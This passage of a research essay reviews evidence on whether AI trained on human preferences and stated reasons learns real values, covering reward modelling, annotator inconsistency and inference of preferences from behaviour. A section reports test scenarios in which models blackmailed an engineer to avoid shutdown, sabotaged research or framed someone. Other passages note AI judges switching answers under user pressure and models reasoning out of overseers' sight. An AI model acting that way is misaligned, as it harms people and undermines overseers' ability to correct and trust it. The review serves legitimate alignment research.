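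Participants liked the process, which typically took 15 minutes. Of the 500, 89.1% felt it represented them well, and 89% thought their value's place in the graph was fair. On every relevant question, more people gave favourable answers than in similar groups that used Polis. A value called "Informed Autonomy" also ranked at the top of the abortion results. It was the most common value among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as a sign that the method can identify expertise. However, this was a single value, and it came up in only 22% of 60 conversations with these people, or about 13.

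Like Petitmengin's guided interviews, these ask people what they pay attention to instead of why they chose. But Petitmengin's participants had just made the choice they were describing. A participant who has never advised a pregnant girl must recall a different choice, perhaps from years ago, or imagine what a role model would do. Many of these answers are probably plausible reconstructions.

Paying attention to something is also different from being influenced by it. The hiring director would probably get a card about recognizing relevant experience that didn't mention her bias. Klingefjord and colleagues want to record what people find worth living by, so they would not see this as a failure, but it means the cards can't be used as evidence of what causes people's choices.

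A more serious problem is that a chatbot writes the card, and choice blindness experiments suggest that people may accept words that aren't their own. A participant who approves a well-written card may be recognizing a value she already had or adopting an attractive new one. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values of this kind are hard to fake, because people learn what to look for only by living by them. They also report that people whose first answers sounded like political slogans felt just as well represented as everyone else, but people can feel well represented by an inaccurate card.

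Researchers could test this with swap trials, in which some participants receive a card written for someone else who discussed the same message. If most accepted it as their own, the 89.1% would mean very little. The stories need a similar check, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story could sway people's votes.

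### Does training on reasons change what models do?

The best evidence that reasons can improve a model's behaviour is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, Claude and models from other companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations, then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They measured each set's size in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

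| Training examples | Size in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | | 19% |

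In the second and third rows, the AI always did the right thing, so the examples differed mainly in how much it explained its reasons. The advice examples were even more efficient. They worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though they only showed the model advising someone else and the tests required it to act on its own. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

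This seems to be good evidence that examples of the right action are not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the reasons alone made the difference. To produce better reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave important decisions to humans. These instructions could have changed the tone and caution of the answers as well as the reasoning. In the advice examples, the final rewrite brought each answer closer to Claude's constitution and may have improved the advice along with the explanation.

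Before training on these examples, the researchers removed the extra instructions, so one example shows an AI explaining that it opposes deception but not the instruction to oppose it. In the advice examples, Claude wrote an answer first and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Some of the reasons that improved the model's behaviour were therefore added after the first answer. A reason evidently doesn't have to be the original cause of an action to influence a model that learns from it, just as a post-hoc reason can influence a person's later judgments.

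But Claude wrote these reasons, and the researchers made sure the reasons supported the behaviour they wanted. Human annotators' reasons may not match their choices. The invented annotators, for example, wrote about accuracy but chose by length, so a model trained on both their comments and their choices might learn to write long answers and describe them as accurate. Kutasov and colleagues did not test what happens when reasons and actions conflict like this.

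The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more facts about the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that teaching models the content of such a document improves how they generalize from later training.

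Even so, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with these methods. A model can apparently learn which values Claude is supposed to have without fully adopting them.

Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less optimistic seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already found one example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios much like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

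The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that training on reasons can generalize further than training on examples of good behaviour alone, while Lindsey argues that training often doesn't generalize far enough. Lindsey's judgment probably deserves more weight on how well current models generalize, because the controlled comparisons used older models and a few kinds of fictional scenario. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

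Lindsey also says that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. This problem resembles human confabulation. The reasoning in Kutasov and colleagues' examples was also the explanation the AI gave to users, not a record of how it reached its answer. A model trained on such examples could get better at explaining itself without describing the causes of its behaviour any more accurately.

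## AI training on preference comparisons

A preference comparison records only which of two responses an annotator picked, so the training data leaves out post-hoc reasons. The choices can still be a poor guide to what annotators value, because some annotators pick a response without preferring it, and many pick the other one when they see the same pair again.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, is the formula that usually connects annotators' choices to a reward model's scores. It gives the probability that an annotator picks response A over response B as 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this formula.

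The probability of picking A is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Only the lead matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probability. The formula is easier to use as odds, because the odds of picking A are e raised to the power of A's lead.

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 80 pick A. The odds are 4 to 1, so A should score about 1.39 points more than B. Another 100 compare B with C and 60 pick B. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, which puts B about 0.41 points ahead of C. A is then about 1.79 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that 86% of annotators would pick A over C, although nobody has compared the two.

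In practice, developers often have only one choice for each pair, and the reward model is a neural network that computes scores from the text. The penalty for each comparison is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.22 if that probability was 80% and 1.61 if it was 20%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

The formula allows for inconsistent choices, such as an annotator picking A over B four times out of five. But it gives each response a single score, so it can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats annotators as interchangeable. If 80% of choices favor A, everyone may lean towards A, or 80% of annotators may firmly prefer A while 20% firmly prefer B. A's score would be 1.39 higher than B's in both cases. Developers who interpret the scores as quality also assume that annotators'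 mistakes are random, but a shared preference for longer answers causes systematic mistakes.

### Annotators who defended the wrong response

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the choice blindness method to preference comparisons. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After ten of their choices, they saw a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to explain why. In four of these ten cases, called swap trials, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

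Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. Wu used AI models to identify which response each explanation was about, then checked their classifications.

| What participants wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that they had not picked this response | 9% |
| A reason based on the response they had really picked | 34.5% |
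| A reason based on the response on the screen | 21% |
| A reason too vague to trace to either | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be called the morning star through an association with the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer claiming that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". This participant clearly made up a reason for a choice they never made, but only about a fifth of the explanations were like this.

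The explanations based on the original response are more ambiguous. Wu takes them as a sign of implicit memory, but these participants may also have written from memory without rereading the page, since they had just read both responses and had no reason to expect a different one. Others noticed the swaps and kept quiet, like some participants in the pupil study by Grassi and his co-workers. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Including the 11 who had objected at least once, 40% of participants showed some awareness.

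Wu argues that it makes no difference to developers whether annotators noticed the swaps, because an annotator who stays silent produces "the same corrupted training signal". But the swaps didn't corrupt the labels, which record the response each person picked, because participants saw the wrong response only after choosing. In ordinary annotation, developers would already have had the correct label by then. The experiment shows that people monitor their past choices poorly or don't speak up when something is wrong, but it doesn't show that they chose badly.

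The result would matter more to developers who train on annotators' written explanations, or who rely on annotators to catch errors in the records. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that went unnoticed for months. Fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. If a similar bug reversed annotators' choices, asking them to review their own records would probably reveal few of the mistakes.

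Wu took the comparisons from a public dataset that already had labels. Participants agreed with those labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. This is a reason to worry about any dataset with one label per pair, but two people can disagree without either being unsure or mistaken.

### Training on reversed labels

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and two billion parameters, on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. The table compares the smaller model's results with what the formula predicts for the invented annotators, 80% of whom pick A over B. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred, in comparisons it hasn't seen.

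| Labels reversed | Invented example: labels that favour A | Invented example: A's lead over B | Wu's smaller model: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

In the invented example, A stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong, but its lead shrinks from the start. Wu found a similar pattern, in which accuracy fell slowly while the average gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged", which is fair at 10% but too strong at 30%, because the smaller model started only about 17 points above chance and had lost a quarter of that advantage.

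A smaller gap between scores does little harm by itself, since halving every score leaves the same response on top. Errors do harm when they change which response scores highest. To measure this, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, took the response each reward model scored highest, and scored these selections with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selections improved on a random choice. At 50% they didn't improve on it at all, because reversing half of the labels at random leaves nothing to learn.

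Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly wiped out what the models learned, while reversing those with the largest gaps did much less damage. Wu infers that mistakes on close calls, where people are easiest to fool, are the most harmful. This is puzzling because the formula suggests the opposite. Reversing the labels on a pair that people split 55 to 45 only changes the split to 45 to 55, whereas a 95 to 5 split becomes 5 to 95. The result should be explained, or at least replicated, before anyone relies on it.

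These experiments show what would happen if many labels were wrong. The human study doesn't show that any were, so the 91% of swaps that participants didn't report can't be used to estimate how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

### AI judges

Developers also use AI models to judge responses in place of people. Wu gave fifteen models the same 200 pairs of responses and, after each choice, calmly told them that they had preferred the other response and asked them to say more. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

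In those trials, the models had explained their first choice. When Wu had them answer with only a letter, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected nearly every time. Wu concludes that many models detect the error by "shallow text matching" instead of by monitoring themselves.

However, the model's first answer was still in the conversation, so it could look back to see what it had chosen. Rejecting a false statement about that choice therefore doesn't demonstrate self-knowledge. A model that accepts the false statement has failed to check its earlier answer or has gone along with the user. Its situation differs from that of a person who can no longer see both responses.

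The models were much worse at keeping their choices under pressure. When Wu correctly told them which response they had picked but said that the other was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. That would be a serious weakness in a judge that people can argue with, but usually nobody argues with an automated judge. Switching under pressure also doesn't mean that a model is mistaken about its earlier verdict. The fifteen models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also well behind the best models of late 2026.

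### Ratings with no preference behind them

Annotators can give bad labels even when nobody tampers with their answers. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that many of these answers were non-attitudes, given by people who had no opinion. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences when asked, so those preferences depend on how the question is asked. For example, people may choose one of two options but give the other a higher rating.

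Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences before they worry about how to combine them. They sort annotators' answers into four types, which they illustrate with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100:

- **Non-attitudes** carry no information about what the person values, so developers should exclude them or give them less weight. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.
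- **Constructed preferences** carry some information, but depend on what the annotator has in mind at the time. A chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, and one annotator scored its reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive.
- **Measurement artifacts** come from a faulty question or a careless reading. One annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the user's words.
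- **Genuine preferences** stay fairly stable over time and across different wordings, and developers can train on them.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They looked only at inconsistent scores, so these numbers don't show how common each type is.

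The classifications also depend heavily on what the researchers thought people could care about. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, and they classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But the annotator who scored the greeting three times may have been careless, which would make the inconsistency an artifact, or may have been comparing the greeting with different alternatives. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

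The paper's estimates of how often annotators are inconsistent are even less reliable. It reports that 20% of similar pairs in PRISM received scores at least 15 points apart, but an appendix gives 55% for the same similarity threshold. The 20% represents 136 pairs, and the two responses were identical in only 65 of them. In the rest, an annotator may have had good reason to score the two responses differently.

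The most direct remedy for non-attitudes is an option to abstain, and people use it when they have it. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), 33 graduate students could say that neither of two responses was better, and they did so in 20% of comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people called the two responses "about the same" in 148 of 821 comparisons, or 18%. If participants in these studies had been forced to choose, a reward model would have learned from those choices as if they were real preferences.

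Developers should keep "about the same" separate from "I can't judge", an option that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. "About the same" means the two responses should have close scores, so developers can count it as half a win for each. "I can't judge" gives no information about either response. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that discards every comparison it predicts to be a tie, and so loses evidence that the two responses are about equally good.

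### Changing the wording

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for constructed preferences in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and in 16.7% of cases the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

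The result depends on whether the requests were equivalent, which a single researcher decided. In one pair, the first version asked how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asked for detailed steps. Elsewhere, the study's researcher assumed that a stated wish to avoid harm should lower the rating. Someone who applied that standard here would rate the two versions differently. On average, though, people rated them almost identically, so the large individual differences went in both directions and may have been partly random.

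Rewording a question is a good test if its meaning stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, for example, asking some annotators whether a response is "helpful" and others whether it "assists the user effectively". If the answers differ, the developers know they are measuring reactions to the question's wording as well as to the response.

Developers then have to choose a wording without guidance from the test. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the question, training people to follow a particular preference model and showing them the quantities it uses each brought their choices closer to that model. These changes could make the scores more accurate if the model describes what people want. But developers who train annotators to follow a model can't then cite the good fit as evidence that it describes people's preferences.

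### Who counts as inconsistent?

*Position* claims that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers didn't measure inconsistency by asking anyone the same question twice, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that nearly a fifth of the verdicts depended on people who contradicted themselves.

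Instead, they grouped requests by theme, such as privacy, and divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much that person's ratings varied across random groups of requests. Someone who thinks it is harmless to ask how schools store grades but very harmful to ask for a pupil's home address would therefore look inconsistent about privacy, even though she is only telling the two requests apart.

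The researchers then repeatedly sampled five people per request and counted the request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 requests, and the combined count of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If the researchers used the combined count, removing the less consistent annotators flipped only about 11% of the verdicts.

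Dropping *any* half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts, especially with only five people per request. Nobody can tell how many of the changes were due to inconsistency without comparing them with the changes from dropping a random half.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. The paper describes this as the shift from removing the inconsistent annotators, but removing half of a group moves the overall average by only about half of the difference between the halves, or 6.6 points. Even so, a developer who filters annotators this way would probably end up with a stricter chatbot without having asked whether the stricter annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

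Statistical methods that estimate each annotator's reliability raise the same problem. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates annotators' reliability and the true preferences together. That makes sense if there is one true preference and annotators sometimes misreport it. But if a minority of annotators has different values, the method may treat their honest choices as errors.

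### The same kidney patients on different days

The clearest evidence that people waver on moral choices comes from studies that asked the same question repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

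When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, people made the same choice about 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, they made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these pairs, the first patient had an elderly dependant and had waited longer, but the second would gain 20 years of life and the first only 10.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In the second study, people had to confirm every choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They took longer over the choices that departed from their usual answer. Participants wavered most when the patients' claims were nearly equal by the participants' own standards, which the researchers estimated from the participants' other choices.

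The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will sometimes change their answer when they see the same comparison again. If someone picks one patient 86% of the time, the model gives that patient a lead of about 1.8 points, so how often she changes her answer indicates how close the choice was. She may follow the same principles every day and still waver because she is nearly indifferent between the patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the outcome matters to the patients, and that a hospital shouldn't decide who gets a kidney by which way someone happened to lean on a given day.

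Combining everyone's answers hides much of this. Across all participants and sessions, 53% of the answers to the pair with the elderly dependant favoured the first patient, so a model fitted to those answers would treat the two patients as nearly tied. But most people had a fairly steady view and disagreed with one another. The average participant made the same choice 86% of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed this up with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair they were comparing. When a Bradley-Terry model was trained on each person's choices, its error rate on new choices was 16 percentage points higher for people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable.

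Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier choices, or working out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend collecting people's reasons too. That could help, but someone who has changed her answer without knowing why may give a reason she came up with afterwards.

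### Asking again, and asking how sure

People may be even less consistent about AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared 75 pairs of responses to their own past queries, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. If we ignore ties, we would expect the same rate from people who pick their favourite 80% of the time, like the invented annotators. They would pick it twice in 64% of cases and the other response twice in 4%.

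The rating format also matters. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students compare pairs of responses and also score each response separately. The two methods gave the same result (the same preference, or no preference) only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases, the student preferred one response when comparing and the other when scoring. In the remaining 28%, the student had a preference by only one method.

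Repeating some items is a cheap way to catch annotators who answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is enough only for a rough check. An annotator whose true consistency rate is 68% could easily score from 50% to 85% on 20 repeats.

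An annotator can pass the test without choosing for good reasons. Someone who always picks the longer response would pass, and so would the hiring director if they always chose Tim over Arya. Annotators can also be consistent while interpreting the question differently from one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order, but they often disagreed with one another about similarity of meaning.

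Errors also don't cancel out if many annotators make them in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that annotators' choices change with their state while they work. If annotators generally become less patient with long answers late in a shift, for example, collecting more labels then would reinforce the bias. Repeating comparisons at different times of day would help reveal it.

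Confidence ratings may help developers find choices people are likely to change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response "much better" preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) supports the idea with an audit of a widely used dataset, in which the strength of a preference helped predict whether another annotator would agree. The audit doesn't show that the ratings work as probabilities, so developers can't assume that "much better" means the same level of confidence for everyone.

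Training only on confident choices, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does, leaves out difficult cases. Boerstler and colleagues note that these cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two options. A model trained without them may have little basis for choosing in the cases where people would most like to know what it will do. Asking several people about each close pair, or the same person several times, would keep the information that difficult cases provide.

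### Thinking before choosing

Wu also suggests having annotators set out their criteria before they choose. This could help annotators who choose by length but say they chose by accuracy. If they had to commit to accuracy and check the facts first, they would find it harder to pick the longer answer and call it more accurate afterwards, and their stated reason could influence the choice.

There is little direct evidence that this works. In the kidney studies, people who took longer tended to be slightly less consistent, but that may be because hard cases take longer. The experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski are more informative because the researchers assigned some people to think about reasons. This made them more sensitive to moral norms, so deliberation would probably change which responses annotators prefer, as well as how consistently they prefer them.

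Asking annotators to write down their criteria before choosing might not improve their choices. An annotator who has to name a criterion may pick one that is easy to defend, such as accuracy, and neglect something she cares about but finds hard to describe, such as whether a reply to a grieving person sounds kind. Developers could test this by having some annotators choose immediately and others write down their criteria first. A week later, they could show both groups their choices and what they had missed, such as a factual error or a cold tone, and see which group stood by its choices more often.

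## Would AI be aligned to rationalizations rather than values?

Asking annotators to name their criteria before they choose helps only if those criteria express what the annotators care about. People think of many of their reasons after judging, so an AI trained on human statements might learn a respectable account of human values rather than the values themselves. This argument has a weak step, because someone can be wrong about why they made a judgment but right about what they care about.

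### The argument

1. The reasons people state often did not produce their judgments.
2. So the values people state are often not the values that guide their judgments.
3. Developers train AI on what people state.
4. An AI system takes on whatever its developers train it on.
5. So AI systems will take on people's rationalizations instead of their values.

Wu comes closest to making this argument, citing Nisbett and Wilson, Haidt and the choice blindness experiments to challenge the assumption that annotators have stable preferences. Wu concludes that the way developers ask for preferences helps to create them. *The limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Nisbett and Wilson's work to suggest that people make up their goals and preferences as they go along. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes a broader claim on different grounds, arguing that no list of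 principles or learned score can by itself keep AI aligned as it becomes more capable.

People are clearly wrong about the causes of some of their judgments. But nobody knows how often they misreport the causes of everyday moral judgments, so the evidence better supports saying that they sometimes do than that they often do.

The step from being wrong about one's reasons to being wrong about one's values is much weaker. Suppose Maria gives £20 to a malaria charity because the fundraiser reminds her of an old friend. When asked why, she says she wants to save children's lives. She is wrong about what caused the gift. But she would stop giving if she read that the charity wasted its money, and she might switch if another charity saved more children. An AI that learned from her explanation that she cares about children's lives would have learned something true.

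People can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose David correctly says he fired an employee for being late. He adds that few things matter more to him than punctuality, but he is usually late himself and doesn't mind when his friends are. He knows why he fired the employee but doesn't realize how little he cares about punctuality in general.

Most experiments on confabulation and choice blindness test for mistakes like Maria's. There is less evidence on mistakes like David's, and it is mixed. People knew their own priorities well when choosing homes but badly when choosing food. To find out how common such mistakes are in moral matters, researchers would have to compare what people say they value with what they do in many situations. They could also tell people that a reason they had given was false and see whether those people changed their minds, as Maria would.

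The argument is more convincing as a claim about bias in the reasons people give. People who need a reason usually pick a respectable one, so their explanations probably mention fairness, care and accuracy too often, and status, habit and disgust too rarely. Even if each person sincerely cares about fairness, an AI that learned from millions of such explanations could overestimate how much fairness matters to people compared with everything else.

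Developers also train AI on choices, which contain no stated reasons. But as Spizzirri points out, someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a wish to fit in. They may also have misunderstood the options or be trying to influence the AI. Spizzirri thinks that no amount of data on behaviour can separate these. This view is too pessimistic about whims and misunderstandings, which often disappear if developers ask again or explain the options. Separating a commitment from a lifelong habit of conforming is much harder.

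The claim that a system takes on whatever its developers train it on could mean that it learns to repeat people's stated reasons, to act on them, or to predict when people will give them. A language model's training text includes novels in which characters give noble reasons for selfish acts, so a model could learn that people rationalize without learning to believe the rationalizations. The danger is greatest if developers reward a system for acting consistently on the reasons people state, because it might then apply a reason in cases where the people who gave it never would.

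Some people would accept the argument without being troubled by it, because they don't think AI should copy people's values at all. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes systems that imitate people's values from systems anchored in ethical principles. It argues that anchored systems are more likely to avoid the naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring what is right from what people do or value. But whoever chooses the principles will rely on their own moral judgments and reasons.

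### Learning from behaviour instead

If people's words are unreliable, developers might try to learn people's values from their behaviour instead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what someone wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, *p*, turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy, *π*, which is what the person would do in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. An AI can observe only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that it knows the policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer couldn't help.

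They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the person wants. Someone with this planner would be very odd, but nothing in their behaviour could rule it out.

Suppose Freya always takes the nightgown on the right, whether or not it is the softer one. The table gives four explanations of her behaviour and what an assistant acting on each one would pick for her.

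| What Freya wants | How she chooses | Assistant's pick if the softer one is on the left | Assistant's pick if the softer one is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one on the right | She takes what she wants | The rougher one | The softer one |
| The softer one | She takes the one on the right, whatever she wants | The softer one | The softer one |
| The one on the left | She takes what she wants least | The softer one | The rougher one |
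| Nothing in particular | She takes the one on the right, whatever she wants | Either | Either |

All four explanations predict Freya's choices perfectly, but they lead to different assistants. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, compares this with two scientific theories that make the same predictions. A scientist who only wants predictions can use either theory. But an assistant has to act on what Freya wants, so it matters which explanation it uses.

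Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, may not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because a short program can construct them from the policy. Two examples are that people want to do exactly what they do and that they want nothing.

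Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour also can't show whether they want something or its exact opposite. For any explanation, there is another in which the person has the opposite wants but acts as if they had the original ones. It predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer.

A sensible explanation has to include much more detail, because people's mistakes are complicated. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to include how much the digits had distorted each price.

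Some of these results are firmer than others. The proof that any wants can fit any behaviour is simple and general. The results about simplicity hold only for programming languages that meet certain conditions, though the conditions seem reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones, and they support this with examples.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them. Reward models usually depend on a normative assumption too, that annotators' mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann think a similar assumption, which they call noisy rationality, is too strong because many human mistakes are systematic.

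Looking at how someone decides could also help show what they want. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a poker hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, because he is so confident, that he will. If Alice were a computer program that estimated its chances from the cards alone, we could guess that its goal was to win money. But this works only if we know what the parts of the program mean, and nobody can yet read a human brain in that way.

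Freya's words would help more than her brain. Even her false claim that she chose the nightgown for its softness is good evidence that she likes soft nightgowns. Speech is also behaviour, so the proof covers it too, and an AI that listened to her would need to assume that people who say they like something usually do. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply accepting people's assessments of themselves, which can change with the order of the questions. But trusting sincere statements up to a point is still much better than assuming nothing, so their proof is a reason to keep listening to people even though people confabulate.

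### Six things AI could be aligned with

Whether it is bad for AI to learn a rationalization depends on what the AI was supposed to learn. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets and finds a problem with each.

| Target | What the AI does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me too literally, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold |
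| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed or irrational, or mean to do harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may choose things that hurt me, or want to control other people |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | I might still want to harm myself or others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | What is good for me may be unfair to someone else |
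| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

Rationalization matters little for instructions, because someone who asks for a train ticket doesn't have to explain why. It also can't directly distort revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour. But Gabriel has other objections to aligning AI with revealed preferences. Emergencies are rare, for example, so people's ordinary behaviour reveals little about what they would want in one. People who have had hard lives may also ask for little because they have learned to expect little, and an AI that served their preferences would help to keep their lives hard.

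Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, in the form of principles that combine several of the other targets, such as John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm others. Gabriel adds that, in practice, AI can be aligned only with people's *beliefs* about what is valuable. Such a belief can be sincere and stable even if it did not cause a particular judgment. The hiring director believes that jobs should go to the best candidate, and an AI that followed this belief would choose better than she did.

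If that is right, the argument rests on a false assumption, that only the values that shape people's judgments are their real values. Whether it is false depends on what a value is.

### Values as whatever drives intuitions

On one view, people's values are the dispositions behind their moral intuitions, whether or not they can describe those dispositions. Participants in Cushman and colleagues' study would then hold the value that people shouldn't be used as a means, even if they didn't know they followed such a principle.

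On this view, things that people find hard to put into words still count, such as a nurse's sense that a reply to a grieving relative is too brisk. The original argument is also most plausible on this view, because a rationalization leaves out what actually moved the person. Developers who accept this view should train AI on verdicts and give little weight to explanations.

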